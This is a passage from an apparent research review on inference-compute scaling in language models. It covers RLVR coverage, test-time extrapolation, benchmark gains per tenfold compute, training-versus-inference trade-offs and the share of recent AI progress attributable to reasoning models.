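In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) agree that coverage falls but disagree about what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage and can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours, so the model may lose rarer approaches that other problems need. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between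 the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

They then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the best evidence against a fixed ceiling. Under the advantage formula above, a group in which every attempt failed would have no effect. But Chen and colleagues score wrong answers −1, and if the software doesn't subtract the group's mean, the update still makes those failures less likely and leaves more probability for everything else.

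Their other evidence is less convincing. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. But a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and the base model would have a 23% chance of solving it in a second set without any further training. The claim that one success in eight attempts leaves no room to improve is also too strong. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will sometimes succeed within eight, but it has only a 72% chance of solving the problem within 256.

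*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it, so both sides are right about different stages. The two experiments above show the reverse order, with coverage falling as training went on, although both may have been too short to show the widening. Setlur and colleagues report that their trained 1.7B model beat its base model both with one attempt and with 32. That is encouraging, but 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up.

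Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in 10,000 to one in three, most users would call that a new ability. The results so far suggest that ordinary RLVR on small models mostly raises the success rate on problems that the base model already solves occasionally. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, since Yue and colleagues tested none above 32 billion parameters, and their longest run in the table had 450 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

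The size of the gain also depends on how much the trained model is allowed to write. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* estimates that reinforcement learning raised the score on the hardest level of MATH by only 6 percentage points when the trained and untrained models used equal numbers of tokens. But the training also taught the model to make productive use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long.

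### Working beyond the training budget

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls continued improvement at budgets far above those in training "compute extrapolation". The budget might be the length of a chain of thought or the number of agents working together. For example, a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training would show compute extrapolation if it kept improving as it wrote up to a million.

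To measure this, Tillman defines the training budget as the 99th percentile of compute per task, weighted by compute. This is the amount N for which 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The maximum would not work, because a model learns little from a single outlier. If a developer trains on ten million tasks at 10¹⁷ FLOP each and one at 10²¹, the outlier uses only 0.1% of the total, and N is still 10¹⁷. For R1-Zero, N is at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per attempt, leaving out attention, based on the limit of 65,536 tokens and the base model's 37 billion active parameters.

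Two numbers then describe the extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares performance beyond N with the trend below it. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, the slope at a larger budget C is the number p for which

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)).

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and the trend predicts 70% at 10N. If it scores 66%, it has gained 6 of the predicted 10 points, so the slope p is 0.6. A slope of 1 means that the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means that the extra compute doesn't raise the score.

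Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving near their training budgets, and that developers began to overcome this only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some domains. Published tests on smaller models support the first claim. Setlur and colleagues ran several open models on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, roughly 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and found virtually no gain beyond 16,000. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a test that forced versions of a 7B model distilled from R1 to keep reasoning by adding words such as "Wait". One version, trained with an older method, got steadily worse as this was repeated. Another held up better through six repetitions but dipped at eight. The evidence from R1-Zero is less clear, because it improved suddenly when DeepSeek doubled its token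 limit, which suggests that it could already use somewhat more tokens than it had been allowed.

The limit also depends on the training and the task. Setlur and colleagues trained models on Countdown with at most 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the models kept improving at 8 to 16 times that budget. In multiplication, models that had not learned to check their work gained at most two points from 16 times the compute. Their 1.7B mathematics model, trained in stages on harder problems and larger budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, kept improving up to 32,000.

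The claim about recent models is much harder to check, because outsiders don't know how much compute the developers used per task in training. A curve that keeps rising to ten million tokens may show extrapolation, or the developer may have trained at that length. MIRI reports that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it studied. This is evidence against unlimited extrapolation, but models could still extrapolate a long way before levelling off. Agent runs that last for days indirectly support Tillman's view. Training on many runs of that length would be very slow, since each update has to wait for the runs to finish, so a model that still makes progress after several days has probably gone well beyond the run lengths used in its training.

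## How much performance does more inference compute buy?

On many benchmarks, every tenfold increase in inference compute adds roughly the same number of points until the score nears its ceiling. As a formula,

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where a is the score with one unit of compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. To gain d points, a user has to multiply the compute by 10 to the power d/b. If b is 10, one more point takes 26% more compute, three more take twice as much, and 30 more take a thousand times as much.

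How much to spend on inference depends on what a point is worth. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, describes a metric that weighs the value of a score against the cost of reaching it. If each point is worth v dollars to the user, the formula implies that the user should stop after spending v × b / 2.3 dollars, because the next dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of points. With b = 10, the user should spend about $4 if a point is worth $1, and about $430 if it is worth $100. That hundredfold increase in compute raises the score by 20 points.

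As with coverage, the straight line is an average over many tasks, and single tasks don't follow it. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks in two agent evaluations in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens an agent needed for a given task varied little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so each task has something close to a threshold, below which the agent nearly always fails. If a benchmark has 100 tasks with thresholds spread evenly on that scale between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the agent solve 25 more, and the average rises in a straight line. For a single task, doubling the budget may change nothing, or it may let the agent solve a task it would otherwise have failed.

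### The o1 chart

The relation became widely known through a chart that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. It showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising in a nearly straight line against inference compute, on a logarithmic axis with no numbers. In an essay on such charts that Forethought published in January 2025, Toby Ord objected that the straight line means compute must grow exponentially for steady gains in accuracy, which is typical of brute force, where one tries the same thing over and over. He pointed out that plain repeated sampling produced similar lines in *Large Language Monkeys*, so the chart alone couldn't show that o1 did better, though he guessed that it did.

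The usual reply is that compute keeps getting cheaper. o3's most expensive configuration cost about $3,000 for an ARC-AGI puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of four each year, which would close this thousandfold gap in five years. Later estimates show a much faster decline. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the lowest cost of reaching various scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which would cut it a thousandfold in about 19 months. This estimate is shaky, since a weighted average of the same trends gives a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 without the lowest score level. It also relies on the prices companies charge, which can fall for reasons other than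 cheaper computation.

Cheaper compute shifts the curve to the left but doesn't make it steeper. If the price falls by a factor f, the score for the same money rises by b × log₁₀(f) points, but the next b points still cost ten times as much. Falling prices therefore resolve Ord's objection for users who can wait, but do little for those who want the best result available today. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that any fixed level of capability became much cheaper in practice, while the best performance kept requiring higher spending.

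Ord also asked developers to plot their models against brute force and against people. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems with brute force, in the form of repeated independent attempts, on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating a single further attempt when all eleven are equally likely to be the best. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but their gains per tenfold increase reached a peak and then shrank. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 points when results were pooled across benchmarks. Starting afresh would then have improved results faster than continuing, provided that something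 could pick out the best attempt.

METR believes that people still gain more than agents do from extra time or money on most tasks. Agents therefore tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

### Seven benchmarks

The broadest measurements on recent models come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran three generations of models from two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks:

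- TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks on a command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues;
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields;
- HealthBench, which grades answers to medical queries against rubrics that physicians wrote.

They added existing results on 71 hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used in an earlier study with the security company Irregular. The combined data cover 12 models.

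On the five main benchmarks, every model worked in the same simple scaffold with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The scaffold replaced older text with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per task, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same answer. In half the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. With five runs per task in each condition, there were 23,880 runs in total.

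The table gives the average gain between the budget that evaluators usually allow and the largest budget in the study. The last column divides that gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget to get b in the formula above.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
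| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That description fits SWE-Bench Pro much better than TerminalBench, where the largest budget was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. The gain also varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

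### Percentages or points?

AISI's own summary of the research gives larger numbers. It reports gains of about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions when budgets rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, or to 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam.

The 22% must be a relative gain, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens and can't have risen 22 points over the last part of it. FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%. The 25% for software is harder to check because the study shows scores at 1 million tokens only as curves on a chart. If it is also relative, it amounts to about 13 points, since scores on the two software benchmarks ended at around 66%.

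Users would probably see smaller gains than these. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold told the model which answers were right, but only 9 points when it didn't. A programmer with good tests gets similar feedback, but someone working on an open research question doesn't. However, the scaffold was deliberately basic, and a more elaborate one might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

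### The plateau on HealthBench

All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that HealthBench scores may depend mainly on what a model already knows, or that the grading may not detect further improvement.

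But the plateau applies to one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate runs, the share of questions with at least one answer scoring above the median for all runs rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the grader, a small language model whose scores often differed widely from those of two stronger models. The researchers argue that these errors cancel because they go in both directions. They can cancel in an average, but the highest-scoring of ten runs is more likely than the others to be one that the grader overrated.

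Splitting the budget across several runs helped much less on tasks that take many steps. Ten runs outperformed one only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each run was too short to make progress. At the largest budgets, ten runs led by 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with a single long run.

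### Do newer models gain more?

AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra compute, but in the full study this holds only for some benchmarks. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute was clearly larger for newer models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, there was little or no trend. Where newer models improved, it was mostly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues analysed this, the exceptions being FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

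Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI found no consistent change in the slope over time. The two studies' results probably differ because they used different tasks. He used the AIME, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents, where a model mostly answers a question without working through a task in an environment. Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark in both studies, and neither found a trend on it.

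His data are also weaker evidence about plateaus. He grouped published results by how many tokens each model had used and averaged the ten best scores in each group, so the groups contain different models. If scores fall in the group with the most tokens, the reason may be that inefficient models write the most, and a good model might still improve with a larger budget.

### Time horizons at larger budgets

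The token budget also affects how long a task models seem able to complete. AISI used its hacking challenges to estimate the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At the frontier, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Around 8% of the challenges were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more.

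Progress also looked faster at the larger budget. AISI had previously estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about three months, though the two figures cover different periods. The trend is probably steeper at the larger budget because a tight limit stops strong and weak models at much the same point, which hides part of the newer models' lead.

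The sevenfold increase in the horizon from 20 times the tokens is measured on a different scale from the percentage scores that follow the logarithmic formula. A percentage score can't exceed 100, while a horizon can keep multiplying without limit. METR therefore distinguishes logarithmic returns from power-law returns, in which multiplying the budget by a given factor always multiplies the result by a corresponding fixed factor. The cyber figures fit a power law in which the horizon grows as the budget to the power 0.65.

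### How many tokens does a longer task need?

For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would take an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

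AISI illustrates this with round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These imply a much steeper relation. Between a minute and an hour, task length grows 60-fold and token use about 1,000-fold, which gives q ≈ 1.7. Between an hour and a week, q is about 1.9 for a 40-hour working week, or 1.3 for a calendar week. Even figures chosen to favour the lower range, 10,000 tokens for a minute and one million for an hour, give q ≈ 1.1.

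Most other evidence suggests that q is near 1. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If an hour's work takes a million tokens, q = 1 predicts 20 million for this task, and q = 1.7 predicts 163 million. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that models with a tenfold longer horizon use about 15 times more reasoning tokens, or q ≈ 1.2, although it compares whole models rather than single tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports values mostly below 1 for mathematical programming problems, but counts only those that the model already solved fairly reliably.

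AISI's fit has a similar limitation, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out long tasks that would have taken far more tokens, and including them might raise q. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. That is in line with AISI's round numbers, but it is the maximum a run used, while AISI's fit concerns the minimum needed to solve a task.

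With q = 1 and the token limit as the only obstacle, 20 times the tokens would have raised the cyber horizon 20-fold. It rose sevenfold, so the models also failed at longer tasks for other reasons.

### Replacing training compute

A developer can also raise the score by training a better model. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds r points, and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds b, then a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10 to the power r/b times as much inference compute to reach the same score. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that this factor lies between 10 and 100. Their curves of equal performance, plotted with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other, are L-shaped. One kind of compute can replace the other near the corner of the L, but along either arm, more of one kind hardly helps without more of the other.

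Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in recent models, using published benchmark results and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main result is that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute, which is the 25-fold figure mentioned earlier. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, though, the models with more training compute used 111,300 tokens, and models with about a tenth as much training compute used 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. He may have mistakenly written a factor of 14 as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but MIRI's post doesn't show the calculation.

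Fourteen is therefore the better figure for tokens. The figure for compute is lower, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. By the usual rule for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times the compute. The reduction can be much smaller, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. At that ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would take about 10 times the compute.

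The estimate is also rough because each group of models spans a factor of about three in training compute, so two models from groups a factor of ten apart could differ by 3 to 30 times. For most closed models, the training compute is itself an estimate. The token counts also seem to be totals for a whole test. If each run went through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once, they come to about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. An ordinary model might write 560 tokens and a reasoning model 8,100, so the comparison may partly measure what training for reasoning adds, on top of any trade-off between training and inference compute.

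Training with less compute and using more for inference saves compute overall only if the developer needs few enough answers. In the earlier example, the training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training with a tenth of the compute saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each answer then takes between 4.5 and 10 times the compute, the extra inference cancels the saving after between 500 million and 1.3 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that point within two weeks, so it should train the larger model. A group with a few thousand very valuable problems would use far less compute in total with the smaller training run, which matters for laws that count only training compute.

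How well inference compute replaces training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models at low and high effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. These results suggest that inference compute is a worse substitute for training compute on hard, long tasks, because a small model that gains little from extra tokens can't use them to catch up. Snell and colleagues likewise found that pre-training was the better use of compute on the hardest problems. Ruiloba Portilla, however, concludes that inference compute replaces training compute best on hard, long tasks. The gpt-oss comparison used only two effort settings per model, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

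### Smaller models trained for longer

This section has so far treated the trained model as fixed, but a developer who expects to sample many answers per question could train a different model. The usual guide to training is the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022. Under this rule, a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model when the developer uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

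Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included that cost. They looked for the best combination of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts per question k under two limits:

- 6 × N × D must stay within the training budget;
- 2 × N × k must stay within the inference budget for each token position.

Under the second limit, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. An inference budget of 140 billion FLOP allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 attempts by a one-billion-parameter model. The smaller model is worse on each attempt, but training it on more text recovers part of the loss without increasing the compute per attempt.

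Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to results from 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They modelled the loss on the test questions (the negative logarithm of each question's coverage, averaged over all questions) and, separately, coverage itself. Under both approaches, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more text than under the Chinchilla rule. They then trained such models, which beat the Chinchilla-sized ones at the same inference budgets, both before and after fine-tuning.

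Developers are already moving in this direction. In the MIRI data, the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by about 42% a year. The main reason may be the cost of serving many users, since a small model saves money even with one attempt per question.

All the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple enough for models of that size. The recommendations for training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore extrapolate far beyond these experiments. The results are also based on coverage, so without a reliable verifier, a larger model that is right more often on its first attempt may be the better choice.

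## How much of recent AI progress is due to inference scaling, and what does it cost?

AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. If most of the gain came from better training, progress could continue without making each task more expensive. If most of it came from longer answers, users pay for the gain again with every task, and progress will slow once the price of a task approaches the value of the result.

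### The measured acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points on it and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, which is 85% faster (Epoch AI rounds this to 90%). Only 17 models set a new record in those four years, so the later pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

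METR's 50% time horizon also grew faster. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January 2026 and compared the doubling times under the old and new suites. The last column converts the new suite's doubling times into growth per year.

| Period | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
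| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The time estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes has a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. It is fairly clear that the horizon is growing faster than before, but much less clear how fast.

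Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, to see which best predicted later results from earlier ones. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

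### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch AI points out that developers used more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months. A break in the trend can't show which of these changes mattered most.

The break's date, April 2024, is compatible with reasoning models as the cause, even though it is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and its 90% interval ends in August, also before the release. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, which can move the break. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one. If the record jumped by that much in September 2024 and then climbed faster, two lines that have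 to meet would do so about seven months before the jump.

The scores of the non-reasoning models are a better reason for doubt. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5. Over the following year, the best score among models that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a steep one, so non-reasoning models were already improving in 2024 at nearly the pace of the reasoning models that followed. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 4 or 5 points in each direction, so the first year may have been less flat than it looks.

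### Longer answers or better training?

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the gain due to training from the gain due to longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it was built on. He plotted scores against the number of tokens written and drew a line through the reasoning model's results at different lengths. The older model's score lay a little below this line. Ord attributed that gap to training, since it is the difference between the two models at the same length. He attributed the rest of the improvement, which came from moving along the line, to longer answers.

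| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and credited about half of the gain to training and half to inference scaling. To isolate the effect of training, they looked at the reasoning model with its thinking mode turned off. Even then, it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this.

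Neither split can fully separate the causes, because the training made the longer answers useful. Models without it, such as GPT-4o, gain little from extra compute. Claude would have lost 28 points of its 34-point gain on MATH without the longer answers, and probably most of the gain without the new training, so the two shares add up to well over 100%. Ord's figures show how much of the improvement a user would lose by not paying for longer answers, but not how much a developer could have achieved by making the old model write more.

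Public comparisons also include the effects of other changes. Anthropic may have improved the underlying model between the two releases, in which case the gain from reasoning training is even smaller than Ord estimated. Comparisons across several generations are harder to interpret, because the base model, the training and the test conditions all change. The testing software can also affect the result. When METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks, it measured a horizon of 9.2 minutes with one system and 6.0 minutes with another.

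Another approach is to prevent models from writing out any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's horizons, measured on models that can reason and use tools, have doubled two to four times as fast. This suggests that models would have kept improving without written reasoning, but much more slowly. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the tasks differ and many of METR's require a series of actions that no model could take in one reply.

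### Can reinforcement learning keep paying off?

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns as developers scale it up. In the charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, roughly 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while roughly 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL trend is about half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

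These returns were good enough while RL was a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, scaling it up tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, scaling RL up tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord concluded that the period when RL gave gains for little extra compute was nearly over, and that developers would have to rely on inference scaling instead.

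Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that there is too little data for such a precise conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had only a few points from which to estimate each slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was so cheap. In a much smaller-scale experiment, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the slope in the o1 chart doubled, the same gain would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more, which would match the returns from inference compute.

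Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote. The highest ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. This is evidence against an early end to the gains, but it doesn't show what caused them. RL may have become more efficient, or developers may have kept up the pace by using more inference compute.

### Paying more or getting more done?

A newer model often uses far more tokens per task than an older one, but the tasks may also be larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that only some of this increase should count as inference scaling. A person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's, so Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost of using AI as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

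The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that a person charges $100 an hour.

| Model | Longest task it does reliably enough | AI cost | Human cost | AI cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| New model A | 8 hours | $40 | $800 | 5% |
| New model B | 8 hours | $640 | $800 | 80% |

Models A and B have the same time horizon, and both cost more per task than the old model. Model A does more work at the same rate, and a developer could repeat that improvement many times. Model B has a longer horizon because of inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, and that kind of progress ends when the AI becomes more expensive than a person. If the next model improved in the same way, it would cost about $82,000 to do a 64-hour task for which a person would charge $6,400.

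Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly resembled model A. He expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain requires disproportionately more compute. Better models move that point towards longer tasks. He makes an exception for the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did depend on spending much more relative to human cost. His charts also use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress happened.

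Token counts support Greenblatt's view, at least for software and hacking tasks. In AISI's data, the tokens needed for a task grew no faster than the time a person would take. *Think Fast* found that token use grew slightly faster than the horizon. At a constant price per token, that would raise the cost relative to a person by only 50% for each tenfold increase in the horizon. Token counts are only a partial check, because long agent runs also incur charges for processing earlier text repeatedly, on top of the cost of reasoning tokens.

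### The price of a fixed result

The largest fall in price is on ARC-AGI-1, where o3's most expensive version cost about $3,000 per puzzle in December 2024. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 14 months later, scored higher at $0.52 per puzzle, almost 6,000 times less. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified its score of 98%. This case is extreme because OpenAI had used an enormous amount of compute to gain o3's last few points, and when returns are logarithmic, a better model saves the most on those points.

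*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found slower but still rapid price declines. It collected current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But running the benchmarks with the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive.

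Epoch AI also points to falling prices in its reply to Ord. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million for the same score. Each token cost about three times as much, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If a new capability costs $50,000 per use when it first appears and the price falls tenfold each year, it will cost $500 after two years. The burden Ord describes is therefore real for each new capability but temporary.

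It is unclear how long prices can keep falling at this rate. Much of the saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. There may also be a size below which no model can work well as a general agent. Epoch AI expects, in a separate analysis, that a shortage of computing power will raise the price of the most capable models, but that smaller models will soon match today's best.

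The price of an attempt also leaves out the cost of failures. If a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, each success costs $4, plus the cost of detecting the failures. A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33 per success, so it is cheaper overall despite its higher price per attempt.

### How large a share?

Epoch AI's trend lines allow a rough estimate of how much progress came from everything that arrived with reasoning models. Between o1-preview's release and June 2026, the trend in the best score rose by 29 points, from the level of ordinary models to that of the latest reasoning models. At their average pace of 6 points a year, ordinary models would have gained 11 of these points, leaving about 60% of the rise attributable to what arrived with reasoning models. At their 2024 pace of 11 points a year, ordinary models would have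 gained 19, leaving about a third. The true share could be higher if, as Ord believes, gains from pre-training were already running out.

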